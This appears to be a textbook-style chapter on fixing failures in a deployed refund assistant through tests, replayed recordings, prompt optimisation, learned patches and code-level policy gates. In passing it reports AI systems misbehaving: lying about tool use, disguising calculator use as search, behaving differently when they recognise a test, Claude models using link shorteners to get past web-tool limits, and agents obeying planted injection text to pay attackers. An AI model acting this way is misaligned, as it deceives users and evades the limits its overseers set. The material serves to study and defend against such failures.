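The person or program that writes the repair should not see all of the test cases. A new instruction not to refund headphones after 14 days would pass every visible case but fail on a held-out case about a speaker. Holding out every case about a given product, or every case that phrases the request in a given way, is more effective than splitting the cases at random, because a random split could put near-copies of the same case in both groups.

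### Replaying a recorded failure

A test needs the same conditions each time, but a live agent's model gives varying replies and its tools read data that change. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this by recording a run at its boundaries, the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. It stores the input, the output and details such as the model version for each call. In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so the run repeats exactly without calling a model. In a cut-point replay, engineers run some boundaries live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

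In one of the paper's incidents, an agent uses an order's ID as the refund amount. The repair adds a cap to the refund tool. The test passes the model's original recorded request to the live tool and checks that the cap blocks the payment. If engineers also stub the tool, replacing it with its recorded output, the test returns the original oversized refund whether or not the cap exists.

Chawla and Koul compared the two approaches on six incidents, including a deleted production file and a share order that confused a sum of money with a number of shares. Each agent made one model call, one tool call and another model call.

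| | Cut-point test | Every boundary stubbed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the faulty code | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Passes the repaired code and a harmless edit | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Detects small changes to the repaired tools | 51 of 192 | 0 of 192 |

For the last row, a program made small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Of the 141 changes that the cut-point tests missed, 110 did not affect how the tools handled the recorded input, so no test based on that recording could have caught them. The other 31 affected only details that the tests were designed to ignore, and none of them let the recorded unsafe action through. But a recording tests only one input, so the shop would still need variants.

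The benchmark shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work on real incidents. It is small, and Chawla and Koul wrote its incidents, repairs and checks together. It used simulated models with fixed replies, and none of the agents had loops or retries. Chronicle raises an error if a stubbed boundary receives more or fewer calls than in the recording, but it can miss a change in their order. It also cannot control calls that engineers forgot to mark. A dangerous tool that runs live needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no harm.

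Engineers have to do a live run of every step that a repair could change, including later steps that depend on it, though payments can go to a sandbox. A cap on refunds affects only the tool and what follows, so the test can use the model's recorded request. Testing a correction to the policy text requires running both the retrieval step and the model live, because the recording contains the old text and the old decision. The live model's replies will vary, so each case needs more than one run.

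### How many runs and cases are enough

If the assistant gets a case wrong in 10% of runs, it will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the runs so far aren't enough to tell a real decline from chance. It defines a regression as a fall in the pass rate by more than a chosen margin. For complex agents that cost $5 to $15 per run, the paper estimates that a single check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

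A simple rule gives the number of cases needed to rule out a side effect. If a repair harms a share r of conversations, the chance of seeing no harm in n random ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so r ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 patients to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

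| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A side effect of 0.2% on the shop's older products would add 96 failures a day to the existing 240. To rule it out, the shop needs about 1,500 cases with no new failures, or about 2,400 if one occurs.

The cases must be a random sample of the traffic in question. Fifteen hundred rewordings of one request would show very little about other requests. In a random sample of all traffic, only about 60 of the 1,500 conversations would concern the new line, so even if none of them showed the side effect, its rate there could still be as high as about 5%.

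The assistant already fails on 0.5% of conversations about older products, or seven or eight in 1,500. To count only new failures, the shop should use conversations that the old version handled correctly and rerun any apparent new failure several times on both versions. Reading all 1,500 results would take staff 75 hours. A program can compare the payments the two versions make, so that staff read mainly the conversations where the payments differ.

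### Replaying ordinary traffic through a new model

Old conversations are an obvious source of large numbers of test cases. OpenAI uses them in a method called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A program picks random user messages from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to that point and has the candidate model write the next reply. Language models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and look for new kinds. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates of unwanted behaviour with those in the simulation.

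For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. The team then improved the simulation and filed revised predictions on April 20, after the release but before any of them had looked at the results. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a prediction of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

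Five of the 20 behaviours show how much the accuracy varied. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

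In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour by a factor of 21. Over all 20 behaviours, it did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer estimate for eight of them.

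Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a separate test with coding agents, a language model simulated the tools' responses, and another model tried to pick the real run from a pair. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator had the original trace, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to other services.

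Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional evaluations.

The method cannot find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 600,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once. For rarer and more serious failures, they still have to write tests that deliberately provoke them.

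Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work than for the others. Public chat data therefore seem useful for a rough audit of a chatbot, but much less useful for auditing an agent that pays refunds.

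The shop can replay its own traffic with payments going to a sandbox. It should use conversations from after the launch to include the new line. Replaying a single reply is also limited, because if the repaired assistant asks for a photograph, the customer's next recorded message still responds to what the old assistant said.

### How test suites go stale

A stored test can become wrong when the policy changes. If the shop extends the new line's window to 30 days, the late-refund tests will fail an assistant that correctly pays those refunds. Each test should therefore include the policy version its pass condition is based on, so that staff can find the affected tests. A tool's recorded response may also no longer match what the live tool returns, even if the number of calls is the same.

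Some tests are wrong from the start because they treat a fault as correct behaviour. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put faults into 145 past changes to three software projects and had language models write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing the faulty code and failing the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced the fault still did. The faults were artificial, and the researchers had chosen ones that the projects' own tests missed, so the shares may differ for ordinary bugs. The shop should take its pass conditions from the policy. If it took them from the assistant's current behaviour, it would make the same mistake, and paying for headphones after 20 days would count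 as correct.

Test suites also become less informative as the system improves. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures and moving those the agent has mastered into a regression suite, where it should pass nearly all of them. That suite can show a decline but not an improvement, so engineers need harder cases too. Because the suite consists largely of past failures, engineers can't use its pass rate to estimate the live failure rate and still need a random sample of traffic.

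Overfitting can happen even if nobody reads the held-out cases. Suppose engineers try 20 repairs that each have a true pass rate of 90%, and they keep the one that scores best on 50 held-out cases. If the results vary independently, that repair will score about 97% on average, purely by luck. A fresh set of cases, used only once on the chosen repair, would give a fair estimate of its pass rate. The engineers can then add those cases to the visible tests and collect new ones for the next repair.

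## Repairing the prompt

Once tests are in place, engineers can start repairs. The prompt is usually the quickest thing to change because editing it requires no model training or new code. For example, when GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt before withdrawing the faulty version. An operator can change four kinds of text.

| Part of the prompt | Possible repair at the shop | Failure it suits |
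|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the assistant to check the product line before it applies a return window | Unclear policy |
| Worked examples | Show two order records from the new line, each with the correct reading | Wrong format or an unfamiliar layout |
| Retrieved documents | Add the 14-day window to the policy text | Missing or outdated facts |
| Stored notes | Keep a lesson from an earlier failure, such as how to handle orders paid with two gift cards | Special cases that recur |

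For the late refunds, the obvious repair is to correct the policy text, which could prevent up to 280 of the 640 daily failures.

Other failures leave less room for improvement. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, call this room headroom:

H = s_max − s_base,

where s_base is the current score and s_max is the best score that any prompt could achieve with the same model. Nobody can measure s_max directly, but headroom is probably small if the score is already high or if careful rewriting doesn't help. If the assistant still misreads the new order records after a clear explanation and several examples, it probably lacks the ability, and better wording won't supply it.

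Instructions are also a weak remedy for behaviour that training has reinforced. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained three open models to follow instructions without any safety training. The models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of harmful requests. A short safety instruction reduced this to 28% for one model, but only to 40% and 57% for the others. When OpenAI instructed a coding model not to mention goblins, the instruction likewise did not fix the cause of the habit, which lay in training.

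### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents Genetic-Pareto (GEPA), an automatic method for systems with one or more prompts. Engineers supply the current prompt, a scoring function, a set of training cases to learn from and a set of validation cases for comparing prompts.

1. It scores the current prompt on every validation case and puts it in a pool of candidates.
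2. It picks a candidate from the pool and runs it on a few training cases.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and writes a new prompt.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same few cases and discards it unless the score improves.
5. If the score improves, the program adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on every validation case.
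6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The choice in step 2 keeps the pool varied. Suppose the shop has three candidate prompts and four validation cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Prompt B | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Prompt C | pass | pass | fail | fail |

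GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every case and better on one. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best. B has the worst average, but it may contain a rule that A lacks. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the candidate with the best average.

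Giummarra and colleagues traced one run. The original prompt instructed DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open reasoning model, to solve a mathematics problem and put the final answer in a box. The first rewrite instructed it to output only the box and to prefer exact values to decimals. The second added a format for multiple-choice answers. The validation score rose from 0.859 to 0.868 after the first rewrite and to 0.919 after the second, so most of the gain probably came from the form of the answers rather than better mathematics.

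### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on the model Qwen3 8B. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each question and changes the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. It uses only scores, while GEPA also uses the text of traces and feedback. A run means one attempt at one task.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
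|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
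| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,937 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark, about six times GEPA's average. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates on the validation cases and learned from only a few hundred.

The comparison favours prompt repair when runs are scarce. It doesn't show that GEPA would still win with many more runs, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have trained with up to hundreds of thousands. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME, where the model may have lacked mathematical skill more than information about the task.

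### Inputs unlike those used for tuning

These tests used new questions from the same benchmarks. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA on a research agent, then tested it on topics absent from both the training and validation cases. The score, which combined correct answers with sound citations, rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks. The agent did better on 287 tasks and worse on 147. Two further optimisation runs also produced significant gains.

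On the 24 validation tasks, the gain had been more than twice as large, from 0.672 to 0.874. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in choosing the best candidate on a small, noisily graded set. They do not attribute it to the memorised answers to training questions that made up nearly half the winning prompt, because these answers did not raise the score even on the questions they came from. The form of the feedback mattered more than these answers. When GEPA received one overall number instead of separate comments on each aspect of the citations, its prompts made the agent worse on new topics. A hand-written version of the winning prompt's advice achieved most of the gain, so engineers can use GEPA to find a repair and then write a shorter prompt themselves.

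Giummarra and colleagues give a formula for the effect of chance. If none of k candidates is really better than the original, the best of them will still appear to gain roughly

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation cases and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single case. They also tested SkillOpt, which adds a document of advice to the prompt and accepts an edit only if it raises a validation score. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, σ was 0.323, n was 100 and k was 20, so chance alone could produce an apparent gain of about 8 points. SkillOpt accepted an edit that gained 0.8 points, and the score on new questions then fell by 6.2. The edit had told the model to include qualifying phrases, which made its answers too long.

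GEPA's results depended on the task. On competition mathematics, it raised accuracy on new problems from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8 27B. On HotpotQA, it helped neither model, and for Qwen it kept the original sentence. Agrawal and colleagues had gained 20 points on that benchmark, but with an older, smaller model that also had to search for the articles. *p1* (2026) also found that GEPA barely improved on the original model in a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

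A tuned prompt can do worse than an untuned one when the tasks change. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. Like the earlier methods TextGrad and REVOLVE, the TextReg method rewrites prompts from written feedback. It discards feedback that applies to only one example and asks for a more general rewrite when a prompt becomes longer or narrower.

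| Model and test | Plain "step by step" prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, logic with five objects | 57.0% | 46.1% | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tracking seven objects | 48.5% | 66.7% | 65.4% | 76.6% |

Fu and colleagues blame narrow rules. The instruction "List each item before counting" helps with any counting problem, but a rule that tomatoes are vegetables helps with very few. Their study did not test GEPA and used models from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems. The shop could likewise choose between a rule about headphones and one that covers every product with its own return window.

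### New training cases from old failures

A fixed set of training cases may stop revealing new faults long before the prompt is good. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, address this with Forge, which combines a search much like GEPA's with a memory of failures. After each failed run, a language model assigns the failure to an existing cluster, creates a new cluster or improves a cluster's description. In one run, an agent followed five of six musicians because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. Forge put both failures in a cluster called "incomplete paginated search", although they involved different apps.

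If the validation score has not improved for 15 steps, Forge generates new training cases, and generates more for larger clusters. It uses four kinds of variation, which might look like this for the shop's late refunds.

| Variation | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Repeat the problem in a new setting | A new speaker after 25 days: refuse |
| Negative | Show where the correction does not apply | Older shoes after 20 days: pay |
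| Boundary | Change the one condition that decides the answer | New headphones after 14 days: pay |
| Stress | Add distractions | New headphones after 20 days, in an order with two older products: refuse |

A second agent checks that each case has a correct answer and fits the intended cluster and variation. Yuan and Qian added the parts one at a time and measured Qwen3.5 35B's average score on eight benchmarks.

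| System | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 55.7 | – |
| With prompt search | 64.2 | +8.5 |
| With random new cases as well | 62.4 | −1.8 |
| With cases based on failure clusters | 68.2 | +5.9 |
| With the four variations | 72.2 | +3.9 |

Most of the benchmarks had about 100 test cases, so the small loss from random cases could be due to chance, but the total gain of 16.5 points is too large to be. With a similar budget, GEPA reached 65.3. ACE, which keeps a playbook of stored notes, reached 67.3 and beat Forge on IFBench. But stored notes can also do harm. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, ACE scored 83, compared with 87 for the original prompt.

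Adding Forge's new cases to the training data also improved other methods on three benchmarks, raising GEPA's results by 5 to 9 points and GRPO's by 4 to 8. A shop that later retrains its model could therefore reuse the cases it generated for the prompt. However, the experiments did not test Forge on a shifted distribution. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Forge's prompt gained 32 points on the validation tasks but only 18 on the test tasks.

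### A learned prefix as a patch

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector. Arif and colleagues' patch consists of 50 extra vectors added to the start of the input, which need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors but not the model's weights. For Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, about 0.003% of the number in the model. The patch file is 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

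In training, the patched model first learns to imitate replies from a safer model. It then learns from pairs of replies to prefer the safer model's reply to the original model's. The safer model can belong to another company, because training uses only its replies. But whoever trains the patch needs full access to the model being repaired, so a company that rents its model would have to ask the provider.

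The table shows the results for toxic language. A prompt counts as a failure if at least one of 25 replies is toxic. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | Failures, original | With "Generate safe responses" | With patch | MMLU, original | MMLU, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
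| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The patch did much better than the written instruction, but it made the text less fluent. Perplexity, measured by a separate model, rose by between 25% and 79%. Aya also lost more than five points on general knowledge.

The patch reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests to 0% in the models trained without safety data. The patched models had the same perplexity, to four decimal places, as the safer models they imitated, which suggests that both gave the same stock refusals. All 320 test requests were harmful, so the test could not show whether the patched models also refuse harmless ones.

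Arif and colleagues also compared the patch with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices inside the model. LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, while the patch reduced it by 69% with about 200 times fewer parameters. LoRA slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch, but engineers can usually remove LoRA's delay by merging its matrices into the weights.

Several patches on one model interfere with each other, so an operator can't treat them like independent software updates. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, Arif and colleagues used a patch to reduce the toxicity failure rate from 100% to 43%, then tried to reduce gender bias as well. Training the same patch further, with old examples mixed in, raised the toxicity failure rate to 58%. Adding a second patch after the first raised it to 83%, and averaging two separately trained patches brought it back to 100%.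 With refusal of harmful requests as a third goal, the toxicity failure rate was 85% with further training and 93% with added patches.

### Conflicts, side effects and running costs

Written instructions can also interfere with each other without being contradictory. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that made GPT-5 mini fail at competition mathematics while keeping the task description intact. The prompt they found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around a rule about the format of the final answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling it in. This was a search for the worst case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary edits conflict. But the length limit that lowered Claude Code's score on one evaluation by 3% also did so in combination with other lines.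 The shop's engineers should therefore test a new rule inside the complete prompt and remove any old rule it replaces.

A repair can also affect requests it wasn't meant for. According to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), making a model check questions for false assumptions worsens its answers to ordinary questions if it checks badly. An instruction to be suspicious of late refund claims could similarly lead the assistant to refuse valid ones.

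Each added token costs money on every call. On the mathematics problems, GEPA's prompt for Qwen increased the average input from 163 to 1,414 tokens. The answers became shorter and arrived about 31% faster, but total token use still rose by 63%. If the refund assistant makes six model calls per conversation, or 300,000 a day, a similar increase would add 375 million input tokens a day. That would cost $750 a day at $2 per million tokens, though providers often charge less for text that repeats at the start of each prompt. A single 40-token rule would cost $24 a day, or about $1 if the assistant retrieved it only for the new line.

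Worked examples usually take more space than instructions. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which selects examples as well as instructions. Instructions still tend to grow, however. The two prompts of Lumer and colleagues' agent grew from a total of 1,069 words to 3,611, and two even longer candidates scored worse.

A repair may also stop working when the operator changes models. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, raising algebra accuracy from 92% to 100%. But a hand-written prompt beat the tuned one on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on algebra with GLM 5. Judging from the percentages, each test had only about 36 questions, so small differences mean little. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B transferred better, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average across six benchmarks by 9.0 points, compared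 with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

When the shop reruns its regression tests on a new model, it should try both the repaired prompt and the original. The prompt may need a different repair for the new model, or the model may handle some cases correctly without the extra instructions, in which case the shop can delete them.

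## Repairing with rules outside the model

A corrected prompt works only if the model follows it, but a rule outside the model doesn't depend on the model's compliance. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a simulated airline's customer-service agent with the airline's policy in its prompt. Between 37% and 66% of the agent's changes to bookings broke that policy, depending on how strictly one reads a clause about customer confirmation.

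### Kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example at the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validate an output's form | A refund request must contain an order number and an amount | A well-formed request for the wrong amount |
| Check a tool call's arguments | The order must belong to the customer in the conversation | A late refund on the right order |
| Cap or forbid an action | No refund may exceed what the customer paid | A smaller refund that the shop does not owe |
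| Route a case to a person | Staff decide on every refund above $200 | Wrong refunds below $200 |
| Filter with a trained classifier | Hold any reply that seems to announce an unpaid refund | Announcements in unusual wording |
| Narrow where the system operates | Staff handle the whole new line | Failures on the older products |

A classifier is the least rule-like of these because it is itself a model. It can fail on unfamiliar cases, as MOOD's guard models did.

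Rules work best against wrong actions. The assistant's 280 late refunds a day all pass through the payment tool, where code can compare the order's date with the return window. The 200 wrong refusals involve no payment to stop, so a rule can at most send refusals to staff for review.

### A refund cap in code

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider. A refund cap has the same three parts:

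```
before pay_refund(order_id, amount):        # trigger
    order = read_order(order_id)
    left = order.price_paid - order.already_refunded

    if order or left is missing:            # check
        block("Pass this case to staff")    # response
    else if amount <= 0 or amount > left:
        block("The limit for this order is $" + left)
    else:
        allow
```

Suppose a customer paid $80 for headphones, got $30 back because the case was scratched, and now returns them.

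- **Good case:** The assistant requests a refund of $50. The code computes 80 − 30 = 50, finds that the request is within the limit, and lets the payment tool run.
- **Bad case:** The assistant overlooks the earlier refund and requests $80. This exceeds $50, so the payment tool does not run. The assistant receives the message about the limit instead and can try again with $50.

The code reads the price from the order database, so nothing the customer or the assistant writes can raise the limit. It subtracts earlier refunds because the assistant could otherwise refund $50 twice. If two requests arrive at the same moment, the code could still approve $50 for each, so the payment system has to lock the order until the first request is finished.

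Engineers also have to decide what happens when the check itself fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) let the tool call go ahead if their checking code crashed, to avoid blocking good calls. For payments, blocking is safer, since staff can still pay later. A rule's wording can also determine whether an action is blocked. Yu and colleagues point out that when the relevant fact is missing, a rule that forbids an action under some condition lets it through, while a rule that requires proof first blocks it. If an order has no delivery date, "block late refunds" would allow the payment, but "pay only if the return is on time" would not.

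### What rules guarantee

A rule needs no training and takes effect as soon as engineers install it. They can also test it exactly. The refund cap must allow $50.00 and block $50.01, and each test needs only one run because the code always gives the same answer. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that a deterministic check made the same decisions on finished records as in simulated live use for all 2,975 tool calls. The shop can therefore run a new rule on old conversations to see which calls it would have blocked, although the recordings cannot show what the assistant would have done next. Chronicle's replay tests, which run the guarded tool live, check that the rule is connected to the tool.

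The cap works regardless of what the model outputs, but only if it applies to every way the assistant can pay out money. If the assistant can also issue store credit, send gift cards or ask staff to make a payment, it can exceed the cap without calling the refund tool. Claude models similarly used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their web tool. The cap is safest inside the payment service, with separate limits on credit and gift cards.

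*ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a deterministic rule can still be wrong, and that a policy can pass its tests without covering every tool and workflow.

### Measured results

NOMOS turns a written policy into rules before the agent starts work. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules, using only conditions from a list people have prepared, such as "the customer has confirmed". Ordinary code then removes or repairs rules that cannot work. During a conversation, a gate applies these rules to each tool call, using facts from tool results and the customer's own messages. It ignores the agent's claims, so the agent cannot unlock a payment by stating that the customer approved it.

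Yu and colleagues tested the gate on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They counted the violations using a separate set of hand-written rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
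| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

These figures apply when every change needs a new confirmation. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the retail gain in the last row almost disappears, but the airline gain remains. The same ten airline rules also reduced violations from 86.9% of changes to 7.1% with a different agent model, Llama 3.3 70B.

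The gate took about three microseconds per decision. Airline conversations averaged 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a more elaborate rule system on customer-service tasks and also found a small effect on speed, with mean running time changing by less than 7%.

AgentSpec's results are similar. In tests with a simulated household robot, its rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In tests with a programming agent, excluding two categories where the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw, the rules flagged 333 of 364 risky programs. People then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. Checking the rules' conditions took under three milliseconds on average. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they tested,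 so the rules would probably miss new kinds of risk more often.

### Gaps and blocked good cases

A rule covers only conditions that someone can state and a program can compute. Of the 40 retail violations that NOMOS let through, 21 involved two policy requirements for which it had no rule. In a separate test, planted text was meant to make a banking agent pay an attacker. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it allowed payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent followed the planted instructions and paid someone in that history.

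Rules can also block legitimate work. The banking test belongs to AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures both attacks and harmless tasks.

| Tasks | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
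| Slack messages | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses on travel and banking could be due to chance, but the other two losses could not. The main rule allowed the agent to act only on people, addresses and files that the user had named. Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has not read yet, such as a link in a colleague's message, and the rule cannot distinguish that link from an attacker's. Broad rules have the same problem elsewhere. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which generic monitoring rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

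At the shop, a rule could block every refund on the new line after 14 days. Suppose 30 customers a day are owed a late refund because their product arrived broken, and the assistant now pays them correctly. The rule would prevent 280 wrong payments a day, saving $11,200 at the earlier cost of $40 each, but it would also cause 30 wrong refusals, losing $750 at $25 each. Sending all 310 cases to staff would avoid the wrong refusals but take 15.5 hours a day at three minutes per case. Alternatively, the shop could ask customers to report damage on a form, so that the code could check that field and send only the damage claims to staff.

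### Conflicts between rules

A rule can block the step needed to satisfy it. Given a policy that agents must authenticate customers first, the language model in NOMOS proposed blocking every tool until they had done so, including the two tools that perform the authentication, which would have stalled every conversation. In a test without the checks that catch such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

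Those checks examine one rule at a time, so two rules that each pass can still block each other. For example, one team might require a return label before it pays a refund, while another requires an approved refund before it issues a label. Rules can also conflict with the prompt. If the shop extends the return window but updates only the policy text in the prompt, the assistant will promise refunds that the old rule blocks. To prevent this, the shop can keep return windows in one table that both the prompt and the rule use.

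Replaying old conversations can reveal rules that work as written but have the wrong effect. In a telecom test, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS produced a rule that forbade the request when the bill was overdue. In recorded conversations that ended successfully, this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

Engineers should also measure each rule's accuracy separately. Reddy and colleagues put four hand-written rules around GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, and its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. They then checked the calls blocked by five candidate rules, including these four, against the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation rule was right in all 161 cases, but the baggage rule in only 2 of 42. Dropping the cancellation rule from the set of five lowered the success rate by two points, while dropping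 any one of the others raised it by three to six. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they give no reason to keep the baggage rule as it stands.

A correct block does not ensure that the agent recovers, either. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The shop could pass the conversation to staff after two of the assistant's payment requests are blocked.

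### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some conditions are easy to state but hard to check with code, such as whether a reply promises an exception to the return policy. A policy-reading classifier can check such conditions. Like an LLM judge, it receives the policy together with the text to judge, so an operator can change what it checks by editing the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, works this way and returns its reasoning along with its verdict. Such a classifier runs outside the assistant and can block its actions as a rule would, but it is still a model and can misread the policy or the conversation.

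Yu and colleagues compared their gate with a language model that read the whole conversation and a policy checklist before every change to a booking. Task success was about the same, but the language model needed 347 extra calls over 250 conversations and raised the average time from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. When the checker was a model running on the researchers' own hardware, the agent completed 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate.

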